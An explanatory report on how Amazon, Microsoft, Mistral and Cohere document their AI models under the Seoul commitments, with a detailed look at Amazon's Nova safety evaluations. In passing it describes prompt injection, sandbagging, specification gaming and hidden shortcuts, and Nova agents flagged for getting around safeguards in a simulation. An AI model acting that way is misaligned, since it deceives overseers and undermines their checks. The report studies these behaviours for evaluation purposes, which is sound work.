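# How Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere document their AI models

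## What did the four companies promise in Seoul, and what counts as documenting a model?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short, are voluntary promises by AI developers to publish a policy on the most severe risks of their models and to be open about how they apply it. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The leading labs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among them, and now publish long safety documents with their major models (a model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT). Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere also signed, but their own models, and what they write about them, get much less attention.

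The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), called the signatories "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". Four more companies joined in February 2025, three days before a follow-up summit in Paris, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

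### What the text contains

Each company's central promise was to show how it was managing its models by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The wording is from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the commitments in an online archive of AI laws and policies.

Eight numbered clauses follow. Under the first five, a company assesses the risks of its models, including before release. It sets thresholds for the level of danger it would consider intolerable without further safeguards, and monitors how close each model comes to them. It also decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Clause VI covers internal governance, meaning who is responsible and what resources they have.

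A company could put all of that in a single standing policy that never mentions a particular model. Two other passages are relevant to what a company publishes about its models. The first is a list of current best practices that the signatories affirmed, which appears before the numbered clauses. It includes testing by people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, protecting unreleased models against theft, and publicly reporting a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The second is clause VII, in which the signatories promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of clauses I to VI.

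### What the text leaves open

Neither passage requires a company to publish a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests and explains why it released the model. The terms "system card" and "model card" don't appear anywhere in the commitments. On any ordinary reading, a single page on what a model does well, where it fails and what it shouldn't be used for would satisfy the promise to report capabilities and limitations. The commitments don't set a deadline for that page relative to the launch or list tests it must cover.

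Clause VII is harder to satisfy with so little effort. It covers clause I, on assessing a model before deployment, and clause II, on checking whether the model has crossed a threshold. To be really transparent about carrying out both, a company would presumably have to tell the public, for each major model, that it had done the assessment and roughly what it found, which is most of what a system card contains.

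But clause VII lets a company hold back anything that would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company judges this itself, and the text names nobody to check its judgment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the exception at the time as a limit on the whole transparency promise. Signatories should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, though only "as appropriate". An outside reader therefore can't tell from a company's silence whether it ran no tests or ran them and told only its government.

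The commercial part of the exception seems weaker for models released with open weights. Several of the four companies release such models, letting anyone download the parameters, which are the numbers set by training. After that, the developer can't withdraw the model or enforce any filter on it. A developer that has given away the model will struggle to argue that a table of safety results is too valuable to share, but it could still argue that the results would help someone misuse the model.

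Clause VIII is even looser. Companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models, so a company could answer "not at all" and still keep the promise.

The biggest gap comes from the definitions at the end, which limit the commitments to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, the commitments don't cover a developer's best model if it trails the leaders. The threshold also rises every time a leading lab releases a more capable model, so a model that would have qualified in May 2024 could fall well outside the definition two years later.

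This loophole is real but awkward to use, because a company would have to argue that its flagship isn't a frontier model, and these companies tend to advertise the opposite. Amazon (2026) launched its newest model, Ergo, as a "frontier open-weights model", and Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) opens with a mission to keep customers "at the frontier of capability". It would also be odd for a company to sign promises that never applied to anything it made. The more natural reading is that each signatory accepted the commitments for its most capable models, wherever those ranked, but the wording leaves this unclear.

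The text also sets no penalty for a company that does nothing. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the commitments in the British announcement but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. There was already reason to think so. At an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the institute that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited.

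### Four kinds of document

Developers publish several kinds of document about their models, and a reader who mixes them up will give some companies too much credit and others too little.

| Document | What it is | What it can tell a reader | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A short document on what a model is, what it is for, how it performs and where it falls short | Whether the model suits a given job | As a rule, whether anyone looked for dangerous abilities |
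| Technical report | A longer paper on how a developer built a model and how it scores | Training methods and benchmark results | Often anything on safety, which its authors are free to leave out |
| System card | A release document that reports safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and explains the decision to release | What the developer tested, found and decided for one model | Whether the tests were hard enough, since the developer usually picks them |
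| Safety framework | A standing policy on which severe risks a company tests for, what results would be unacceptable and what it would then do | What the company has promised to do | Whether it did so for any particular model |

A safety framework and a system card are much more useful together than apart. Without system cards, outsiders can't see whether a company follows its framework. And if a company publishes a system card but has no framework, it hasn't set limits in advance, so it can always decide afterwards that its test results were acceptable.

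A document's title doesn't reliably show what kind of document it is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Policy", OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" and Microsoft's "Frontier Governance Framework" in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three are safety frameworks under the definition above. IBM, another Seoul signatory, had summarised its existing governance practices, but METR did not count the summary as a safety framework because it contained no plan for severe risks.

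A system card differs from other model documentation mostly in the kind of test it reports. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. One demanding version, the uplift study, compares how well people do at a dangerous task with the model and with only the help they could get without it. A refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, is much easier to produce, but it measures behaviour, which can change while the underlying ability stays the same.

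A Mistral post on its largest model, Large 4, includes measures of both capability and refusal. The model scored 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and patching software vulnerabilities, which are skills that a defender or an attacker could use. It refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, but because Mistral released the weights, anyone who downloads the model can try to train the refusals out of it.

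### The four companies

The leading developers' scores give a point of comparison for the other four companies. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent AI testing company, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general capability index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. No model with downloadable weights scored above 32.

Amazon's cloud customers can rent its Nova models, whose weights it does not release. Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is Amazon's first open-weight model and has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). How Ergo compares with rival models depends heavily on the task. In Amazon's own comparison, it beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one public coding test (74.2 to 71.3), lost to it on Amazon's private software tasks (65.4 to 85.3), and scored 21.3 on a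 test of scientific work where GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9.

Microsoft sells software and cloud services, including access to OpenAI's models, and owns a stake in OpenAI. It also builds two lines of models of its own. Phi is a family of small models with open weights, and MAI is a newer and larger line that Microsoft sells to customers. Microsoft now also uses MAI for some features that used to run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). By Microsoft AI's own figures, its November 2026 model, MAI Code 2, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

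Microsoft may be closer to the leading AI developers than its reputation suggests. In October Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff that a new in-house model called MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a quarter of the computing power for training. The account comes from 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. Base models have been through only the first stage of training, and the tests were private, so this is weaker evidence than a public score for a finished product.

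Mistral, based in Paris, sells models and computing to businesses and governments that want AI under their own control, and it releases the weights of many of its models. It trained the trillion-parameter Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*. The preview version scored 38 on an older edition of the Artificial Analysis index, which used a different scale from the October figures. This was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, though Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, listed open models from four Chinese developers ahead of it. Mistral improved the model with three more weeks of training before releasing its weights, but graders in blind comparisons that Mistral published still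 preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code on 78% of prompts.

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells to similar buyers. Cohere (2026) describes its market as governments and highly regulated industries, and many of these customers run its software on their own machines. The company builds the Command family of language models and tools for searching documents, and it has released the weights of several Command models. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha. The deal still needed regulators' approval, according to Potter (2026) in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*.

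Cohere's standing is the hardest of the four to judge. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked its Command A+ second for how quickly it starts to answer, while the top models for intelligence all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In December, Amazon compared Ergo with twelve other models, none of them Cohere's. Cohere seems to compete on speed and privacy.

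The Seoul commitments do not divide companies into tiers. Cohere signed the same clauses as Anthropic, and any leeway in the definition of "frontier AI" depends on the model, not on the company's size or fame. People sometimes call developers like these four "second-tier", which is a fair description of how capable their models are and how much attention outsiders pay them, though perhaps not for Microsoft.

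Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere described their promise in different terms in the UK government's announcement, to which Mistral contributed no statement. David Zapolsky of Amazon stressed transparency about how companies manage "potential risks of frontier models". Brad Smith of Microsoft wrote that frameworks would have to keep pace with the science. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, listed misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop as the most pressing concerns, and wanted effort to go first to the risks most likely to cause problems. His concerns differ noticeably from weapons, cyberattacks and automated research.

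A company could therefore keep the promises it made in Seoul and still publish far less than a leading lab does, or publish just as much about other dangers. These four may have used the leading labs' system cards as a template, published the least that those promises allow, or written a different kind of document for readers with other concerns.

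## What do the leading labs put in a system card?

The system card descends from a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish this standard record with each machine-learning model, so that potential users could compare models and see whether one worked worse for some groups of people than for others. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the card's nine sections: the model's basic details, its purpose, the groups or conditions that might change its results (such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph), the measures used to test it, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical questions, and advice on its limits. Mitchell's team meant the card to fit on a page or two, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence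 models* (2021), and illustrated it with a program that detects smiles and another that detects toxic comments. Model cards spread widely, but *What's documented in AI* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 of them, found that developers often skipped the sections on limitations and evaluation.

Unlike a smile detector, a general-purpose model might help someone build a weapon. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card of about 60 pages with GPT-4. More than 50 outside experts had probed the model in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and OpenAI printed answers from an early version next to answers from the released version. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI did not publish a safety framework until December 2023, so readers of the card could see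 what the testers had found but could not tell which findings would have stopped the release.

### The newest documents

Anthropic released its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are one model with two levels of protection. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

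*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of a long series of system card reviews on a blog, outlines Anthropic's system card for the pair. The card begins with a summary of training, followed by the tests that Anthropic's safety framework requires. These cover biological threats and the risk of a model acting on its own, and they include a report by METR on what Mythos can do. Later chapters cover cyberattacks, safeguards, and the model's behaviour when it works as an agent, taking actions such as browsing or running code. One of the agent tests is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the model. Anthropic also assesses the model's welfare, a subject outside the Seoul commitments.

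These documents are very long. The card for the previous version had more than 200 pages, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, and the one for Fable 5 in June had 319. Some of the results in them are small but useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes Vending-Bench, a test where the model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 did best at the "high" effort setting, although Anthropic first wrote that it did best at the maximum. Maximum effort therefore doesn't always produce a model's best results, and a developer that tests for dangerous abilities at only one setting could underestimate them.

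OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September as a web document with a change log at the top. Six days later it revised the section on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developer intends, to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on a familiar test and badly on a new one. OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Another section covers what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which the model's written reasoning considers how it will be graded.

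One of the main results for Astra, according to OpenAI's summary of the card, is that it handled unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. A developer can easily improve either figure by making the other worse, so the two together are much better evidence than a refusal rate alone.

Google publishes a short model card for each release and a separate report on severe risks for its most capable models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. About 12 deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, seven with cyberattacks, 15 with harmful manipulation, and at least 30 with loss of control, the danger that a model escapes human oversight. On AI research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", but it also found that AI is taking over some parts of the work, with humans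 still involved.

Google also assesses Argon for cheating, overreach and specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Such behaviour is hard to count. For example, if a developer penalised a model in training for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model might keep taking them but stop mentioning them. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would then think it had become more honest.

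### Nine things to look for

The leading labs arrange their documents differently, but the contents overlap enough to give a checklist for the four companies.

1. Model identity and intended use. The developer names the exact version and explains what it is for, what it is not for and where it fails. This is the core of the original model card.
2. Training data and compute. The developer describes where the data came from and how much computation the training took. The leaders are weak here. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google zero for disclosing which of its products supply usage data for training.
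3. Capability scores. The developer gives results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and compares them with those of other models.
4. Refusal and content-safety tests. The developer measures how often the model declines harmful requests and, ideally, how often it wrongly declines harmless ones.
5. Dangerous-capability evaluations against named thresholds. The developer gives test results and the level it had set in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model without extra protections "could pose severe risk".
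6. Tests for deception or other misaligned behaviour. The developer checks whether the model lies, cheats on tasks, hides what it is doing or acts differently when it suspects a test.
7. Outside testing. A named organisation examines the model before release, and the developer publishes what it found.
8. Safeguards and the release decision. The developer describes its protections and explains why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.
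9. Publication on release day. The document is public by the time customers can use the model.

Items 5 and 6 cover different dangers. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, divides severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, which is a useful way to distinguish the two items. A model that would never deceive its user can still help that user make a weapon, so good results on item 6 can't make up for leaving out item 5.

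Item 8 is the hardest to judge. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests a sensible test, which is whether a reader can follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. A long list of scores followed by an announcement that the model is safe fails this test.

A company can also meet an item in part. If it writes only that it tested for biological risk, readers learn that it considered the subject, but not which test it used, how the model scored or what score it would have found concerning.

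### How the tests work

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is one of three benchmarks that come up repeatedly in these documents. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but don't give instructions for it, so that they could be published. Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives about 25%. A low score is fairly reassuring. A high score shows that the model knows many relevant facts, but knowing them may not be enough to get an experiment to work.

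ProtocolQA gets closer to that practical skill. It belongs to LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. The model reads a laboratory procedure that contains an error, along with a description of what went wrong, and has to choose the change that would fix it. A beginner would most need help with this kind of troubleshooting. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model had to write its own answer, which makes a lucky guess much less likely. It used them in tests such as those in its system card for o3 and o4-mini.

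Cybench measures hacking ability with 40 tasks from four competitions in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text. The model can run commands on a computer, and it either finds the string or doesn't, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. The tasks are self-contained puzzles, whereas an attack on a real company takes many more steps and someone may notice it.

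All three cost less to run than tests on people and are useful for identifying weak models. They are much less useful for strong models. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, the score can't show whether it is slightly or far more capable than the test requires, and the developer needs a harder test.

One option is expert red-teaming, in which specialists such as virologists or professional hackers spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how good the help was. They can follow up an interesting answer, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. But the result depends on who the experts are and how long they have, so two teams could reach different verdicts on the same model.

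In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign ordinary participants to work with or without the model. In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. Such studies probably provide the most direct evidence available on whether a model makes a difference. However, they are slow and expensive, the groups tend to be small, and writing a good plan is very different from carrying it out.

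The developer still has to estimate how much danger to the public the score implies. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Developers use a good deal of judgement in choosing a threshold, though it may look like a precise measurement.

Leading labs combine several methods. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The Claude evaluations included the uplift trial, red-teaming by the consultancy Deloitte, part of LAB-Bench, and a test of whether the model could help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

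All of these tests can understate a model's abilities if it refuses to answer. A well-trained model may decline a question about viruses that it could answer correctly, and the tester may then mark the refusal as a wrong answer. Developers therefore test a version that doesn't refuse, often called a "helpful-only" model, to find out what the model can do.

Suppose two developers each send their model 1,000 harmful requests. Model A is very capable and refuses almost all of them, while Model B is weaker and refuses fewer. The figures are invented, on the assumption that each model is as accurate on the requests it normally refuses as on the ones it answers.

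| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 98% | 70% |
| Share of its answers that are correct | 85% | 30% |
| Correct harmful answers with refusals working | 17 | 90 |
| Correct harmful answers with refusals removed | 850 | 300 |

With refusals working, model A answers 20 of 1,000 requests and gets 17 right, while model B answers 300 and gets 90 right. Model A looks much safer, but if someone removes the refusals from both models, it gives 850 correct answers, 50 times as many as before and nearly three times as many as model B. A developer that published only the refusal rates would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone worried about a determined attacker. Testing model A's knowledge with its refusals in place would be even more misleading, since it would score 1.7% and seem to know almost nothing.

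How much this matters depends on how hard it is to get past the refusals. When a company runs the model on its own computers, attackers have to find a prompt that works, and the company can watch for them and close their accounts. Open weights remove both obstacles, so the developer of an open-weight model should care most about the last row of the table. A document for such a model that reports only the first row omits the number its readers most need.

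Even a version without refusals might recognise a test and do worse on purpose. In the Argon report, Google examines this possibility in its tests for chemical and biological weapons. The worry is fairly new, and a company that doesn't address it is far from negligent. Testing only the version that refuses is a more basic mistake.

### Where the leaders fall short

The leading labs don't always meet this standard. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published them a week later. The card it eventually published was six pages long, and an AI governance expert called it "meager", Fortune reported. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and drew similar criticism.

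OpenAI went further that spring and published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". The definitions in the Seoul commitments leave the same loophole open, and it is understandable if smaller companies noticed that one of the world's best-resourced developers used it.

Google's record has improved since then, but the timing of its cards is still hard to judge. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index, dates Argon's card to 13 October. For almost two weeks, the public had Google's claims about what Argon could do but not the card. Item 9 is judged from the day customers can use a model, so an early announcement isn't a failure in itself, but most of the press coverage may be over before anyone can read about the risks.

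Labs write much less about minor models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, which covers a lighter model from August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for limitations and acceptable uses. That is reasonable if little has changed, though readers have to trust Google on that. Since Google writes so little about Flash, it would be unfair to expect a 300-page document for one of Microsoft's small Phi models. The Argon report is a better comparison for a flagship such as Amazon's Ergo or Mistral's Large 4.

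Anthropic has almost the opposite problem, because its cards contain so much that even Mowshowitz, who reads them closely, now concentrates on what has changed. The 5.2 card presents part of its alignment assessment as an update to earlier work, so a newcomer has to read more than one long document to follow the argument. Under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz also strongly disputes Anthropic's reasoning about one way a model acting on its own could cause harm. That reasoning may be wrong, but publishing it lets critics challenge it in detail, which they couldn't do with a two-page card that had no safety results.

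## How closely do Amazon's Nova and Ergo documents follow the system card?

Amazon splits the contents of a system card between two documents. On launch day it publishes a technical report and model card for its Nova models. This includes a page or two on severe risks, with verdicts but no test scores. For two models, Amazon published a separate evaluation about two months later that included many of the missing scores. It describes both evaluations as "system-card-style", so it evidently had the leading labs' template in mind.

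### Three domains and three thresholds

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework at the Paris summit in February 2025 and presented it as part of its response to the Seoul commitments. The framework covers three domains, each with a single threshold.

| Domain | A model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Instruct a non-expert well enough to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, with material help beyond public research and tools |
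| Offensive cyber operations | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them, again beyond existing tools |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks |

These thresholds are high. A model that got a beginner most of the way to a weapon, but not reliably, would stay below the weapons threshold, as would a model that did nine tenths of an AI laboratory's research below the AI research threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so a model can trigger some protections before it reaches the higher one, but Amazon has no such intermediate step.

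None of the framework's thresholds is numerical, such as a WMDP score that would stop a release. This is understandable, but it leaves release decisions to Amazon's judgement. The framework also has no domain for loss of control, a major subject of Google's Argon report.

The framework sensibly requires two evaluations before release. A "maximal capability evaluation" finds the most a model can do, and then a "safeguards evaluation" checks whether its protections are good enough. Amazon also promises to publish "information about the frontier model evaluation for safety and security" in connection with each launch, in documents such as service cards. It doesn't specify how much, so a sentence might be enough.

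### What customers get on launch day

The first Nova models came out in December 2024, two months before the framework, so Amazon could not yet measure them against its thresholds. They were Pro, Lite and Micro, which produce text, and Canvas and Reel, which produce images and video. Amazon organised the safety section of its report on them around eight dimensions of "responsible AI", including privacy and veracity, and described tests by its own staff and outside firms, as well as automated attacks. Later Nova reports keep this structure and add a section on the framework.

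In its report on Nova Premier, then its most capable model, Amazon (2025) named the dangerous-capability evaluations it had run, including WMDP, ProtocolQA and Cybench, but gave no scores. Amazon said Premier was "below the critical threshold" for weapons and cyber operations and didn't meet the threshold for AI research.

Amazon was much more open about ordinary capabilities. Its main results table includes margins of error and several tests on which other models outscored Premier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Premier scored 57.1%, while the two Claude models and the OpenAI model in the comparison scored between 65% and 71.4%. Amazon's willingness to publish these unflattering results makes the lack of safety scores more noticeable.

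The report is just as vague about refusals. Amazon wrote that its tests ensured "consistent rejection of unsafe or ambiguous prompts" but gave no refusal rate. It also named several outside testers and what they examined. For example, the consultancy Deloitte looked at scientific knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the firm Nemesys Insights looked at threats to nuclear facilities. Amazon didn't report what either found.

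On 2 December 2025, a year after the first Nova family, Amazon published a report on four Nova 2 models and reused much of the earlier safety wording. It had tested Lite and Pro in detail under the framework. It tested Omni, which handles text, images, video and sound, less thoroughly, and left Sonic, a voice model, out of those tests. The only table in the chapter on responsible AI shows how well Nova 2 detects unsafe text written by other people, a skill that Amazon calls "not directly related to model safety".

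Amazon wrote in the Nova 2 report that the models were below the weapons threshold "while we continue our assessments". The framework requires testing before deployment, and Lite was already on general release. Perhaps the remaining work was optional, but Amazon may also have launched Lite before its main outside study of weapons risk was complete.

Amazon's cloud division also publishes service cards for customers choosing a product. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers to a voluntary questionnaire on the OECD's website, reuses the Nova card's description of itself as an overview of methodology. For severe risks, the answers refer readers to Amazon's safety framework and the Premier evaluation. The service card therefore seems to be a model card in the original sense, although the safety framework lists service cards as a place for safety results.

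None of this makes up for how little Amazon discloses about training data. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gave Amazon zero for naming the sources of its licensed data, and AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2* found no public summary of the data used to train the Nova 2 models.

### What the Premier evaluation found

In July 2025, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues supplied many of the missing scores in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. All seven authors were on Amazon's responsible AI team for Nova. They compared Premier with Nova Pro, the best model in the first Nova family.

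Premier scored slightly higher than Pro on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, with 84% on the biology part (two points higher) and 66% on the chemistry part (three points higher). The gap was much wider on practical tests. On ProtocolQA, where the model has to correct a faulty laboratory procedure, Pro scored 34% and Premier 48%. On BioLP-Bench, a similar test with open-ended answers, Pro scored 10% and Premier 23%. Amazon used a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, so some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

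Krishna and colleagues describe the WMDP scores as typical of leading models, which they say generally score between 40% and 90%. Almost any model that does clearly better than guessing would fall within that range. Premier's biology score is near the top.

For a study of Premier, Nemesys selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and left out any question that appeared in WMDP. Three experts scored each answer blind for accuracy, completeness and safety. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond".

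Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% false-negative rate but don't say what total they divided by. The 44 answers are 56% of the 78 direct answers and 37% of all 120 prompts, so neither total fits. A false negative here is presumably a dangerous prompt that the model failed to turn away, so the total would be the number of prompts the experts had marked. That number would have to be 72, the only whole number that gives a rate of 61% after rounding.

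On that assumption, simple subtraction shows how well Premier distinguished the dangerous prompts from the rest.

| | Marked "Definitely Should Not Respond" | All other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 72 | 48 |
| Answered directly | 44 (61%) | 34 (71%) |
| Refused or partly deflected | 28 (39%) | 14 (29%) |

Premier refused 39% of the prompts that it most needed to refuse and 29% of the others, a small difference for a system meant to tell them apart. Some of the other prompts may also have been risky, so some of those refusals may have been correct. But the result is very hard to reconcile with the "consistent rejection" that Amazon described at launch.

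The direct answers were also good, averaging 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness, with a risk score of 4.2, where lower is safer. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

Amazon concluded from this that Premier was safe to release. The argument depends on the threshold, which requires more than accurate expert answers. The model must also help materially more than public sources do, and the person it helps must be able to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. Nemesys had not shown either, so "not sufficient" is a fair description of its evidence.

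However, the study couldn't show whether Premier had the missing parts of the capability, because it had no comparison group working without the model. Amazon's own framework treats such a group as the defining feature of an uplift study. Amazon's verdict makes sense only if a model counts as safe until a test shows that it has crossed the threshold. Most people would probably expect a safety test for biological weapons to rule that out first.

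The verdict is also broader than the study. Amazon declared Premier safe for the whole weapons domain, but the Nemesys prompts dealt only with biology. The evaluation covers chemistry only through a multiple-choice test and has no separate results for radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Ability or safeguards?

The cyber results have a different problem. Krishna and colleagues tested Premier on 40 hacking puzzles from Cybench and on security knowledge. Premier scored higher than Pro on the knowledge tests but no higher on the puzzles, and the researchers concluded that its extra knowledge had not made it more capable of real attacks.

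The examples they describe suggest another explanation. In one of the six, a content filter stopped Premier before it finished. In several others, the model outlined a correct approach but didn't carry it out. Krishna and colleagues attribute some of this to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the puzzle score partly measures the effects of alignment.

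They may also be wrong, since weaker models often describe plans they can't execute. Rerunning the puzzles without the filters and refusals would test this. Under Amazon's framework, a maximal capability evaluation should involve such a run, but Krishna and colleagues don't report one.

Amazon's internal security staff also tried to get Premier to help with malicious software and with finding unknown vulnerabilities. They found that its guardrails worked well, but this is again weak evidence about the model's underlying ability. Amazon published no success rate for these attempts and named no outside reviewer for the cyber domain.

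Amazon did ask METR to review the results on AI research. METR read complete transcripts of six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, and rescored Premier's work by hand. Every solution either didn't run or was clearly worse than the reference solution. This is the most convincing part of the evaluation, because a content filter is unlikely to be why a program crashes. METR saw no sign that refusals were hiding greater ability, and thought better prompting or modest further training would probably not change the result.

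METR also read logs from a simulation in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on research projects. It found no early signs of sabotage or strategic deception. But filters had been active, so it recommended repeating some of the tests without them to rule out sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability.

That simulation is the closest Amazon came to testing for misaligned behaviour. Other AI models acted as judges and flagged conduct such as using tools unsafely or getting around safeguards. Over 100 rounds, they flagged 17.4% of the individual agents running on Pro and 32.2% of those running on Premier. The share of scenarios with at least one flag rose from 33% to 56%.

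Krishna and colleagues suggest that Premier was flagged more often because it is capable of more complex interactions. That is plausible but not very reassuring, since such a test should detect more capable models that misbehave more often. They add that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold, but this was almost inevitable. Amazon's thresholds cover weapons, hacking and fully automated research, so a model could ignore many safeguards without reaching any of them.

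### A better study with fewer details

In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) repeated most of these tests and added new ones. Their results allow a comparison of three models.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
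| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The Virology Capabilities Test, which was not in the Premier evaluation, measures the ability to troubleshoot difficult virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on it, and both Premier and Lite score higher. Krishna and colleagues give the experts' score to show how hard the test is, but then compare Lite only with other Nova models. A leading lab's system card would normally discuss models outscoring experts on a test like this.

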